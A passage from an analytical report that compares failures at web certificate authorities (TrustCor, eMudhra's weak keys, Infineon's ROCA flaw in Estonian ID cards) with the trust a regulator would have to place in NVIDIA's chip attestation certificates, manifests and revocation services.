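Rachel McPherson, who ran TrustCor's CA business, answered Reardon the same day. McPherson wrote that TrustCor shared no officers with the other companies, that its owners had not changed in seven years, and that someone might have registered similarly named companies in the United States to harm it.

McPherson replied at greater length after Mozilla (2022) sent the company a list of questions, now acknowledging that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had once shared a group of investors. McPherson said that this arrangement had ended in mid-2021 and that the founders had transferred TrustCor to its employees, although the legal work was unfinished. This account is hard to reconcile with seven years of unchanged ownership.

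TrustCor had better answers on other points. It said an "exclusion agreement" barred its investors from any control over the CA. According to the company, the MsgSafe app had never got past the trial stage, most of its testers were employees, and temporary developers might have added the kit for their own reasons. TrustCor also said it had chosen its auditor from the official list and that the auditor had left out Phoenix by mistake. McPherson objected that if sharing an investor made one company answerable for another, most CAs would come under suspicion.

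### Is a bad connection enough?

Mozilla had given TrustCor two weeks to answer and had published the possible outcomes in advance. TrustCor would keep its place if it showed that the accusations had no merit. If they were well founded but TrustCor had not misused any certificates, Firefox would reject new certificates and keep accepting old ones until they expired. If TrustCor had misused certificates, or if it backdated new ones to get around the cut-off, Mozilla would remove it sooner. The threat about backdating mattered because Firefox would go by the certificate's own date instead of a log's timestamp.

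Mozilla chose the middle option and set the cut-off at 30 November 2022. It relied on facts that TrustCor had not disputed. The two companies had shared officers until at least 2021, the same person ran both the CA and MsgSafe day to day, and a developer hired by TrustCor had access to the readable source code of the spyware kit. Mozilla considered such close ties to a malware distributor unacceptable in a CA.

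Microsoft also stopped accepting new TrustCor certificates. On 15 December, Google announced a stricter policy than Mozilla's, citing a "loss of confidence" in TrustCor's ability to protect Chrome's users. From about 7 March 2023, Chrome rejected all TrustCor certificates, including those issued before the decision, so site owners had less than three months to replace them.

The case for distrusting a CA over its ownership alone is that a malicious CA could issue legitimate certificates for years and then forge one to attack a single target, so a clean record is weak evidence of its owners' intentions. Certificate Transparency makes such a forgery harder to hide, but Firefox did not yet require it in 2022, and the logs do not cover email certificates, which TrustCor also issued. A company that keeps changing its account of who owns it is also unlikely to report its own failures truthfully.

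However, nobody showed that Measurement Systems or Packet Forensics had ever influenced a TrustCor certificate. Browser makers were judging TrustCor partly by another company's conduct, and a rule against bad connections has no obvious limit. A patient critic could compile coincidences about any CA with complicated ownership. McPherson's point about investors is fair, but it fits TrustCor poorly because the company's ties to Measurement Systems ran through its officers and software as well as its shareholders. Some of the coincidences Google listed, such as the little-known auditor, would have meant almost nothing without those ties.

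Mozilla weighed TrustCor's risk against its value, as it usually does with authorities, and TrustCor had little value to offset the suspicion. Google could reach only about 35% of the site names in TrustCor's certificates, and 59% of those used a TrustCor certificate, so roughly a fifth of all the names were both reachable and using one. TrustCor replied that many of the names belonged to home devices that were not always online. When it described its value to users, TrustCor relied heavily on MsgSafe, the product that had contained the spyware kit.

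### A private key of 4

The eMudhra case could be judged without inferring motive. On 30 April 2025, the company generated keys for 24 intermediate certificates, and eight of those keys provided almost no security. Six belonged to intermediates for website certificates and two to intermediates for signing software, according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026).

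The eight keys used a standard elliptic curve, P-384. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is a point Q = dG, where G is a fixed, publicly known point and dG is the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from Q when d is a random 384-bit number, since there are about 4 × 10^115 possibilities. Each of eMudhra's eight private keys, however, was below 256, so an attacker could compute G, 2G, 3G and so on up to 255G until one matched the public key in the certificate.

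In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) used a laptop to recover private CA keys belonging to eMudhra. One key was 4, another 56 and another 115.

eMudhra blamed a faulty script that had made a second, weak set of keys with labels much like those of the proper set. The flaw lasted almost 18 months and got through two independent audits, as eMudhra itself acknowledged in a statement cited by Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Sectigo, another CA, had also cross-signed all eight intermediates in May 2025 without noticing. Anyone with a copy of the certificates could have run the test in less than a second, including the auditors, Sectigo and the browser makers. Weak keys have come out of chips as well, among them the ones in Estonia's identity cards.

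A researcher known as Wayne found the flaw on 17 October 2026 while checking certificates in the CCADB, the root programs' shared database. Wayne signed "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys. Only someone with the keys could have done that, so the signatures proved the compromise without a forged certificate. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, offers the signatures for download so others can check them.

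### From the first report to the cut-off

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* give exact times for the first evening. The later dates come from Apple, eMudhra and press reports.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Google receives Wayne's report and blocks the keys in Chrome the same day |
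| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives a report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes blocking the intermediates in Firefox |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes the eight intermediates |
| 19 October | Apple begins blocking the six website intermediates |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks the intermediates; Mozilla makes the incident public and removes the root above them |
| 22 October | eMudhra announces that it is leaving the business |
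| 23 October | Apple blocks the same root |
| 7 November | eMudhra revokes eight more intermediates |
| 10 November | eMudhra files a full incident report |
| 16 November | Last day on which Chrome and Firefox accept new certificates under eMudhra's other root |

Mozilla took just under three hours. Neither Mozilla nor Google had to wait for eMudhra, and both used their browsers' block lists, so users did not have to install anything.

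Mozilla made a separate decision to remove the root, emSign ECC Root CA - G3. Jackson, who works for Mozilla, wrote that Firefox did not need the removal. Mozilla removed the root for the sake of other programs that copy its list of roots but cannot use its list of blocked intermediates. It expected that users of those programs would be unable to reach some servers until the servers changed certificates.

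The removal did the most harm to eMudhra's customers, who had done nothing wrong. The company estimated that it would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. The public logs contained no certificates from the eight weak intermediates, so these customers had apparently received theirs from intermediates with sound keys under the same root. The absence of such certificates also indicates that nobody had used the weak keys to attack browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency, but the logs can't show whether other software was attacked.

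### eMudhra leaves the business

eMudhra apologised, and on 22 October it withdrew from the global market for website certificates. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, stressed that the company had revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of their discovery and that no data breach had resulted. Srinivasan also blamed "social media amplification" for the pressure on the company. Website certificates brought in only 1% of eMudhra's revenue, and the cost of complying with the rules had been rising. For DigiNotar distrust meant bankruptcy, but eMudhra could give up a minor product line. A company that has already decided to leave also has less reason to answer a browser maker's questions.

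Some of eMudhra's customers had to switch twice. By 28 October, a group of American customers with about 30,800 certificates under the removed root had switched to certificates under eMudhra's other root, emSign Root CA - G1, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). Less than two weeks later, InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities and research institutions, announced that using G1 was no longer viable. It switched to another CA, SSL.com, and asked its members to replace their certificates by the end of 16 November. InCommon was probably the customer that had just switched to G1, though eMudhra did not name it.

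People in India reported that Firefox could no longer open two government sites, including the one where small businesses register. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public ticket for the incident, links to both reports. The Indian IT ministry set up a special team to investigate but called the effect on India "very limited", according to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026). The ministry noted that eMudhra's domestic digital signatures, which Indian law regulates separately, were unaffected. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) reported that officials were also asking other operators whether they had similar problems, and had promised details after the inquiry.

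The ministry accused some social media accounts of fearmongering, while India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that an attacker with the keys could impersonate websites, steal passwords and make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted publisher. Both statements could be true, since the ministry was describing the damage so far and CERT-In the damage that was possible. But the ministry had some reason to play the matter down, because eMudhra was one of very few Indian CAs that the major browsers accepted. Unlike the Dutch government in 2011, the ministry is not known to have asked browser makers for a delay.

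### Who had to prove what?

eMudhra's G1 root posed a harder problem than the weak keys. Nobody had found a weak key under it. Google and others asked eMudhra how it generated and looked after its remaining keys, and were not satisfied with the answers. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would reject certificates logged after 16 November. The reason it gave was that eMudhra had not responded in ways that "convincingly prove" that the risk stopped at the keys already known to be weak. Mozilla put the same date into Firefox's source code. Microsoft scheduled something harsher for 16 November, an update to remove four eMudhra roots, including G1, from the list its Edge browser trusts by default.

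At first, eMudhra could argue for holding back its answers, because the incident-reporting rules give a CA 14 days for a full report and hasty accounts of a root cause are often wrong. But the 14 days had run out by early November, and eMudhra's full report came on 10 November. A browser maker also has to protect its users before the deadline passes. eMudhra's record counted against it too, because in 2024 it had entered four new certificates in the CCADB about two months late. According to an incident report on Mozilla's tracker, that lapse came to light only in November 2025.

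The report of 10 November justified some of Google's suspicion. It covered eight more intermediates, whose keys eMudhra had generated in the same session in April 2025. These keys were a different type, RSA, and were not weak. But when eMudhra's staff imported the private keys of all sixteen intermediates, the keys passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer, outside the tamper-resistant hardware meant to hold them. eMudhra therefore could not show that it had followed its own published rules. It had revoked the eight additional intermediates on 7 November.

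There was no evidence that anyone had copied the RSA keys. eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for revocation, but had marked the first eight as compromised. A commenter asked why the company did not also treat the RSA keys as compromised if it could not show that it had handled them properly. eMudhra had not replied by 14 November.

The researchers had to present company records and a decompiled app before Mozilla asked TrustCor to explain anything, and the burden of proof then shifted to TrustCor. In eMudhra's case, Wayne's signatures immediately proved that eight keys were weak. Google then presumed there might be more problems and asked eMudhra to rule them out, though nobody had yet alleged any in detail.

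Such a demand can be unfair, because no company can prove that it has made no other mistakes. Google's version was more reasonable than it sounds, because eMudhra had the script, the records of the session and the staff who ran it. Outsiders could see only the public keys, which look the same whether or not someone has copied the private ones. eMudhra could have described early on where each key had been and which programs had handled it. When it did so for sixteen keys, the account was damaging. TrustCor likewise knew more about its owners than anyone on a mailing list could.

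The penalties also varied with the strength of the evidence. Browser makers blocked the eight weak intermediates outright within three days. Chrome and Firefox had doubts about the G1 root but no proof of compromise, and they kept accepting its existing certificates. Mozilla treated TrustCor similarly. Google did not follow this pattern with TrustCor. It rejected all of the CA's certificates, even though it had checked them and found them in order. Google may have seen little to gain from waiting, since so few working sites used TrustCor certificates.

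### Software with its own list of roots

When a browser maker blocks an intermediate, it protects only software that reads its block list. Suppose an attacker uses one of the eMudhra keys to forge a certificate for a company's update server. A server supplies its own intermediate certificates when a program connects, so the attacker's server can send the weak intermediate. A program will accept the forgery if it trusts the root above that intermediate and checks neither revocation nor the public logs.

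There were two such roots because of Sectigo's cross-signature. One was eMudhra's G3, and the other was AAA Certificate Services, an old Sectigo root that does not expire until 2028. Mozilla had stopped trusting the Sectigo root for websites in 2025.

Protection was uneven on Apple's own computers. Safari and Apple's Mail program had blocked the six website intermediates since 19 October. But curl and git, which programmers use to download files and code, check certificates against a separate file. Both tools come with macOS or Apple's developer kit. For chains that lead to a root in this file, they ignored both Apple's block and eMudhra's revocation, according to Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026). Apple fixed this in macOS 27.2.1 on 9 November. Until then, administrators could delete the roots from the file by hand, but this risked breaking connections to sites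 with legitimate certificates.

Many other programs contain lists of roots that their developers copied years ago. Nesbitt (2026), in *Trust Stores Are Dependencies Too*, scanned 6,877 widely used software packages, which are ready-made components for building applications. He found 28 with a usable list and added one from a separate sample. Of these 29 lists, 26 contained at least one unexpired root that Mozilla had removed. Ten included the eMudhra root, and 17 included the old Sectigo root. One list dated from 2011, though its developers had released a new version of the package in September 2026. Three packages still included roots from StartCom, a CA that Mozilla removed in 2017, and those roots don't expire until 2036 or later.

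These figures measure neglect better than danger, because the packages use their own lists in different ways. Some use theirs only if the computer has none, or only when a programmer asks for it. Others rely on it for every connection. A few load it alongside the operating system's list, which can restore a root that the system's maker has deleted. Nesbitt may also have undercounted, because his scanner could not read lists built into compiled programs.

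Repairs spread slowly through this kind of software. The developers of certifi, a list of roots that many Python programs use, dropped the eMudhra root within days. But each Python installation on a computer can hold its own copy, and pip, the tool that installs updates, contains another. A user has to use the old pip to download the new one. Some companies delay all software updates as a precaution against tampered releases, which also delays the removal of a bad root unless they make an exception.

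Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where such lists are stored. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a forgotten device that never checks for revocation could keep accepting forgeries until somebody updates it or a root it trusts expires.

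## What would a regulator have to take on a chipmaker's word?

Browser makers judge a CA from public logs, yearly audits and incident reports that anyone can question. A regulator checking NVIDIA's chips would have much less evidence. NVIDIA publishes root certificates and reference values, but the regulator would have to take the company's word for what happened in its factories, which firmware is genuine, and whether a chip's certificate is still valid.

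NVIDIA designed its attestation services for confidential computing, in which a company checks that someone else's hardware is genuine before sending it sensitive data. NVIDIA and that company both want to detect cheating. A regulator is in a more awkward position because the chips' operator, who is also NVIDIA's customer, may be the one cheating.

### From the root certificate to the key in a device

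NVIDIA sets out the whole chain for a switch tray, a unit that links the processors in a rack:

1. The root CA signs its own certificate. An internal NVIDIA service stores and manages it.
2. The root certifies an intermediate for the product, which NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters.
3. The product intermediate certifies further intermediates for the manufacturing sites.
4. A site's intermediate certifies the key in each device. The private half of that key stays inside a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, and signs the device's reports.

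The TPM's manufacturer certifies a second key, which proves possession of that particular TPM, so the regulator also depends on another company's factory.

The site intermediates are the most exposed part of the chain. Someone who controlled one could certify any number of false devices without access to headquarters. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* gives the fingerprints of the root, the product intermediate and four site intermediates for one switch tray, so a verifier can recognise them. The site intermediates are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The gaps may have an innocent explanation, but an outsider cannot tell from the list whether intermediates with the missing numbers exist. A CA would have had to list all its intermediates in the CCADB.

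NVIDIA supplies the first three certificates in the BlueField-3 network processor's chain with the firmware image and adds the fourth, which is for the individual device, during production. The last two are created each time the device starts. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that NVIDIA can change after manufacture. The other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and its key signs the measurements. Only the fourth certificate has to be added in a factory, and that step is the hardest for a regulator to observe.

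AMD and Intel use a similar structure for their server processors: a self-signed root certificate, an intermediate certificate, and a certificate for a key specific to one processor. Both tie the processor's certificate to its firmware version, so a machine needs a new certificate to prove that it has installed a security update.

A regulator interested only in NVIDIA's chips might still have to take AMD's or Intel's word. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that a Hopper system still passed NVIDIA's attestation check after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver. According to the reply, the graphics processor (GPU) signs measurements of its own firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver directly. The server's main processor, usually made by AMD or Intel, is responsible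 for checking the driver. Intel (2026) recommends checking both chips together and warns that a GPU check alone is not a complete basis for confidential computing.

Other organisations may eventually be able to certify a device's key too. Engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom are drafting a specification for this at the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. The draft leaves revocation out of its scope, and its section on finding out which keys a device has is still a placeholder.

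### Reference values, certificate status and the hosted verifier

A website can use its certificate without the CA's help until the certificate expires. NVIDIA, however, continues to take part in checks on a chip long after selling it, through three online services.

The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the reference values. NVIDIA signs a manifest for each release of its driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The manifests cover firmware, hardware settings, the state of the chip as it starts and runs, and what NVIDIA calls "Signed Opaque Data". A verifier needs the manifests for the exact driver and VBIOS versions that the chip reports. The verifier compares each measurement with the expected value at the same numbered position, and checks that the two manifests do not both list a value for the same position.

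Anyone can list and download the service's manifests, each of which has a hash and a date of last update, according to the wiki of the IETF, a standards body. NVIDIA signs the reference values for networking devices under a separate root, so a thief who stole the keys for certifying devices could not use them to approve false firmware.

NVIDIA's second service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), as CAs do, to report whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown. It covers the chips' certificates and those used to sign the manifests. In NVIDIA's published sample, an answer is valid for one day.

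The sample also shows how much depends on the status server's own key. The server's certificate was valid from October 2023 to October 2026 and included a standard marking that lets verifiers skip checking whether it has been revoked. Web CAs use the marking too, since otherwise a status server would have to confirm the status of its own certificate. But anyone who had stolen the server's key could have declared revoked certificates good until October 2026.

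The third service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), does the whole check. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, NRAS queries the other two services and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what that result contains, including whether the signatures were valid, whether the measurements matched, whether the chip's debugging features were off, and an identifier for the chip.

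NVIDIA runs NRAS in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that can produce its own attestation. This could stop intruders or NVIDIA's own staff from tampering with results unnoticed. The regulator would still have to know which software should be running in the enclave, and NVIDIA is the obvious source of that information.

### What an outside verifier still needs

Intel's verifier, Intel Trust Authority, relies on NVIDIA by default to check NVIDIA's chips. It verifies the Intel processor itself but forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verifier, NRAS, then checks the signature on NVIDIA's answer and copies that answer into its own result. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel Trust Authority returns no result. A regulator that hired Intel to check NVIDIA's chips would therefore, by default, still be taking NVIDIA's word for them.

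Intel also offers a local verifier that examines the GPU's report itself instead of calling NRAS, but it still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate statuses. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost that stores copies of both on the customer's premises, for networks with little or no internet access. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

A regulator could go further and write all the checking software itself. It would still need NVIDIA's root certificate once, a manifest for every approved driver and VBIOS version, and fresh status answers for as long as the chips ran. It could store the manifests, but a standard verifier would reject them once the certificates used to sign them expired, unless NVIDIA had signed them again. In a sample result that Intel publishes for two Blackwell GPUs, those certificates expire in late 2027, while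 the chips' own certificates last until the end of the year 9999. The regulator could program its own verifier to accept signatures that it had archived before the certificates expired, but it would still need manifests for new firmware.

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the hosted service highest for security and lowest for local control. That makes sense for a customer that trusts NVIDIA and worries about making mistakes in its own installation, but for a regulator that wants to hold NVIDIA to account, local control is part of security.

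When someone checks a GPU through NVIDIA's online services, NVIDIA also collects their internet address and data that uniquely identify the GPU. It promises to delete these when it no longer needs them. A regulator that used the services would be telling NVIDIA which chips it was inspecting and when.

### What NVIDIA promises, and to whom

NVIDIA publishes certificate policies for its device identity service and a page for reporting problems. A CA publishes a similar document but must also follow outside rules, the Baseline Requirements. NAVER Cloud Trust Services, a Korean CA, states in its policy that these requirements take precedence wherever the two conflict. The requirements do not bind chipmakers, and no root program supervises the certificates inside chips.

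NVIDIA's contracts show who it expects to be responsible for what. NVIDIA sets special terms for customers who use its attestation services, in addition to a general software licence (NVIDIA, 2026). The table compares these terms with a CA's duties to the browsers.

| | What a CA must do | What NVIDIA's special terms provide |
|---|---|---|
| Key protection | Keep its keys in tamper-resistant hardware, subject to audit | A general reference to standard industry practice; the customer must give NVIDIA the information this requires |
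| Revocation | Revoke within 24 hours in the most serious cases | No deadline for NVIDIA; a customer that stores copies of NVIDIA's data must promptly tell its own users about revocations |
| Outside audit | Undergo one every year and publish the auditor's statement | NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect the customer's usage records; no audit of NVIDIA |
| Notice of incidents | Post a preliminary public report within 72 hours | No duty on NVIDIA |
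| Liability | Generally cover browser makers' losses from claims over its certificates | The customer accepts all liability for products it builds on the services |

The comparison is a little unfair to NVIDIA, because these are terms for selling software, and a company would more naturally put its rules on keys and revocation in a certificate policy. Still, the CA has to satisfy the browser makers that rely on it, whereas NVIDIA's customers, who rely on its statements, have to keep records for NVIDIA and let it audit them.

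The terms also suit a regulator poorly. They require a paid licence for commercial use and allow free use only for developing a product. NVIDIA (2025) offered a free version of its attestation services for research "AS-IS", with no service guarantee, and forbade customers to use it in production. A regulator that inspected thousands of chips every day would need its own agreement with NVIDIA, or a law requiring the company to cooperate.

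NVIDIA undergoes outside audits of other kinds. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* describes SOC 2, a yearly examination of security controls under American accounting standards. A SOC 2 report covers only the systems the company includes in its scope. Symantec's partner CrossCert had passed its own audits after cutting their scope, so the regulator would have to ask whether NVIDIA's SOC 2 scope included the factories' signing systems.

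NVIDIA has a product security team that investigates reported flaws and publishes bulletins (NVIDIA, 2022). This works well for bugs that customers have to patch. But if a factory mishandled its signing key, the failure would be in NVIDIA's own procedures, and a product bulletin might never mention it.

### Certifying a false device

A chipmaker could fail a regulator in four ways. It could certify a device that does not exist or is not what it is claimed to be, publish false reference values, revoke certificates wrongly or fail to revoke them when it should, or do any of these things on a government's secret orders.

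Suppose a company buys 1,000 AI chips and wants to hide 100 of them. It bribes someone at a factory to certify 100 extra keys, which it keeps on an ordinary server. The company then registers 900 of the real chips, plus the 100 extra keys as if they were chips. The software on the server can report the right measurements, because NVIDIA publishes them, and it can sign any nonce that the regulator sends. The regulator receives 1,000 valid responses, which matches the number of chips delivered, and the company runs the 100 unregistered chips unobserved.

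Almost nothing in the responses would reveal the fraud, because the false certificates would carry a genuine NVIDIA signature and nobody outside NVIDIA and its factories knows which keys should have received certificates. The regulator could compare the registered identifiers with a list of the chips NVIDIA had shipped, but this would help only if the person who took the bribe could not add to the list.

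Other signs would come from outside the certificates:

- An inspector might visit the data centre and find fewer chips than the register shows.
- The regulator could set each chip a heavy calculation with a short deadline, which an ordinary server would miss.
- The same key might answer from two places at once, which would suggest a copy.

The chipmaker may also be careless rather than dishonest. If a factory gave its chips guessable keys, anyone with the certificates could discover this, as Wayne did with eMudhra's certificates, but could not tell whether the factory had kept copies of keys that were hard to guess. Attackers with physical access can also extract keys from some genuine devices that the chipmaker endorsed correctly.

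### Publishing false reference values

A chipmaker could also sign a manifest for firmware that does not do what the regulator believes it does. For example, the firmware might under-report how much work a chip had done. The chip would measure the firmware correctly and the measurements would match the manifest, so the check would pass.

An outsider can see that a new manifest has appeared and can keep a copy. If the chipmaker gave one regulator a different manifest from everyone else's for the same version, the two signed copies would prove it, but somebody would have to compare them, as with the tree heads of Certificate Transparency logs.

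Even a manifest that everyone has seen contains only hashes, which don't show what the firmware does. To find out, an outsider would need the source code and a way to build exactly the same firmware from it. The developer with the modified driver had also asked whether anyone could reproduce NVIDIA's measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't answer that question.

It is much easier to notice when a manifest wrongly rejects good chips than when it wrongly accepts unapproved firmware, because the owners of the rejected chips complain. NVIDIA repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changed the hardware measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 didn't recognise the change as legitimate, so genuine chips could fail attestation with a message about mismatched measurements. NVIDIA published an advisory explaining that the failures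 were not a security vulnerability. An operator whose unapproved firmware passes has reason to keep quiet, so a regulator could infer little from an absence of complaints.

A regulator would also depend heavily on NVIDIA's explanation of the Hopper repairs, because a repaired chip and a tampered one can produce the same kind of error, and NVIDIA is best placed to say which changes it made.

### Revoking wrongly, or failing to revoke

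If NVIDIA revoked the certificate of a sound chip, the owner would soon find out, because the chip would fail its next check. The status service signs and dates its response and can include a reason, so the owner would have evidence for a complaint. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning. A signed response, even with a reason, would not prove that the decision was justified, but the regulator would know there was something to investigate.

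A failure to revoke is harder to detect. If a thief copied a chip's key and NVIDIA knew but did nothing, the service would keep returning "good", as DigiNotar's did for the false Google certificate. An outsider could expose this by signing a message with the stolen key, but would need to obtain the key first. Waiting for the certificate to expire would not help, because it is valid until 9999.

NVIDIA might have an understandable motive to delay revoking a site intermediate whose key had leaked, because revocation would make every chip certified under it fail verification, including the genuine ones. The alternative is to revoke only certificates known to be false, but that requires a reliable list of the genuine ones, which nobody had after DigiNotar's break-in.

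### Acting under secret orders

A government might force a chipmaker to do any of this and forbid it to tell anyone. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are American companies, so other countries would worry mainly about the United States. A government with power over a factory abroad could also pressure the staff there. An American regulator would have less reason to fear its own government's orders, but the danger would matter a great deal if several countries relied on the same checks to monitor an agreement between them.

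A secret government order would leave no evidence beyond what the ordered act itself leaves. If a chipmaker were ordered to revoke a certificate, chips would still fail, though the stated reason might be false. A certificate issued under such an order for a false device would look like any other certificate. NVIDIA's special terms for its attestation services don't promise to tell customers about government orders, and a gag order could override such a promise anyway.

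If the chipmaker hosted the verifier, a government could order it to pass particular chips whatever their reports contained, without needing a false certificate or manifest that outsiders might discover. A regulator could prevent this by running its own verifier and keeping the original reports. If it also worked from stored manifests and status answers, its inspections would stay private. Otherwise, the government could order the company to hand over its records of which chips the regulator had checked and the internet addresses the requests came from.

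## What happened when endorsed hardware failed the people relying on it?

Relying parties have already dealt with some of these failures in smaller chips. In 2017 researchers showed that security chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been generating weak keys for at least five years. The chips were in the identity cards of more than half of Estonia's population. Estonia blocked the weak keys and took the card's supplier to court, but it repaired the cards and kept using the same chips. Google, the FIDO Alliance and Intel have permanent arrangements for dealing with bad device keys, and these too target keys, models or firmware versions rather than manufacturers.

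### Weak keys from certified chips

The flaw affected RSA, an older alternative to elliptic curves. An RSA private key consists of two large prime numbers, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N. The key is safe only if nobody can work out p and q from N. Infineon's software library, probably to save time, did not choose its primes freely. It built each one to a formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

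M is a fixed product of small primes, so only k and a vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has 37 bits and a has 62, so the library chose each prime from about 2^99 values instead of 2^256.

Even 2^99 is far too many to try one by one. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, uses an existing mathematical method that recovers a whole prime once about half of its bits are known. A correct guess at *a* supplies enough bits, and replacing *M* with one of its divisors reduces the number of guesses. Breaking a 1024-bit key then takes at most three months on one processor core, and a 2048-bit key at most 100 years, with an average of half that. The work divides easily, so a thousand cores would break a typical 2048-bit key in about 18 days. The attacker needs only the public key, not access to the chip.

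Anyone can also recognise an affected public key in microseconds, because dividing N by M leaves a distinctive remainder. Outsiders could therefore find the weak keys, as Wayne later did with eMudhra's, though discovering the pattern took much harder mathematics.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) later put the number of chips at a billion or more. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) lists passports, driving licences and access cards among the affected products, along with Trusted Platform Modules in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. Modules of this kind also sign the reports of NVIDIA's switch trays.

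### How the warning missed Estonia

The researchers told Infineon about the ROCA vulnerability in February 2017, and Infineon told its clients that month, according to a thesis based on interviews with 41 Estonian experts (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020, *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*). One client was Gemalto, which made Estonia's identity cards. Estonia first learned of the flaw on 30 August, from the researchers, and Gemalto's official notice arrived a day later.

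Infineon said Gemalto was responsible for informing Estonia of the flaw, according to ERR News, the English service of Estonia's public broadcaster. Gemalto said it had passed the information on in time, but the Estonian authorities denied this. Some of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees suspected that the companies wanted to keep the flaw secret until they had a fix. Another thought a big corporation had not understood how much a small customer depended on its cards.

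An official warning from an Austrian organisation that used affected products reached EU governments on 20 June. It named two card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used public certification records to examine whether Estonia could have recognised that its card was affected. They traced the two products to their chips and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. Estonia's card was not among them, because it used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library. Only someone who realised that the library was the common factor could have connected the warning to Estonia's card.

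### Nine weeks, then a suspension

Estonia kept accepting the weak keys for just over nine weeks. Residents used their ID cards to log in to about 5,000 public and private services and to sign documents. Revoking the certificates at once would have disrupted health records, tax services and the government's document exchange, and local elections with online voting were close. Nobody knew of an attack, and the researchers had not yet published their method. When a summary of their study came out, the police board, which issues the cards, still saw no reason to suspend or revoke anything, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*.

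Like the Dutch government in 2011, Estonia was judging credentials that its own services needed, but it had a better reason to wait. DigiNotar's intruder had already used a forged certificate, whereas the attack Estonia faced was theoretical and due to be published on 30 October, so Estonia had time to prepare a repair.

The cards' firmware also happened to contain elliptic-curve cryptographic functions, which the flaw did not affect. RIA and its contractors wrote an update that switched the cards to these functions. Cardholders could use a card reader at home to install the update online and receive certificates for new keys, or have this done at a police office. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) dates the software's release to 25 October and the start of the main campaign to 31 October. Technical problems appeared immediately, which Valtna-Dvořák blames on the lack of time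 for testing.

On 3 November the police board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said in a statement published by ID.ee, the card's official website, that he knew of no identity theft but that the threat had become real. Suspension, unlike revocation, can be temporary. Holders could still renew a blocked card online, and the card remained valid as a physical document. Other countries revoked their affected certificates outright, but Estonia waited until 1 April 2018 to revoke those that nobody had renewed.

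RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* reports that people had renewed 494,000 cards by the end. Most of the remaining cards had not been used electronically for a year, but about 30,000 had. Documents signed earlier kept their legal force because Estonian signatures carry a timestamp. Cybernetica, an Estonian security company, explains in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that the timestamp proves a signature was made before the flaw became public. Chrome's cut-off dates work on the same principle.

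The repair depended on luck as well as preparation. RIA admits that Estonia would have suffered far more if the firmware had contained only one cryptographic library. After the repair, Estonia still trusted the same chips from the same supplier for everything except RSA.

### What certification and audits missed

The faulty library was in products certified under two respected schemes: Common Criteria, in which independent laboratories test security products for national authorities, and the American standard FIPS 140-2. Some of the products had reached Common Criteria level EAL 5+, towards the upper end of its seven-level scale. Certification can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, yet it did not reveal the flaw. University researchers found it by studying large numbers of keys that the chips produced, without seeing the library's code.

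Part of the explanation is that Infineon submitted the library for certification as compiled code, without the source. The laboratories also have a conflict of interest, as CA auditors do. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Svenda, 2025) describes the conflict as one between analysing a product rigorously and keeping its vendor as a customer. Svenda, who helped discover the flaw, adds that users of certified products do not know what the laboratory tested.

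Certification has some value. Janovsky and colleagues matched 362 certified products to publicly known vulnerabilities and found that products certified to higher levels tended to have less severe ones. The level had no clear relation to the number of vulnerabilities. Estonia's repair drew little interest within the certification system. One of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees was surprised that no other country asked who had tested the update.

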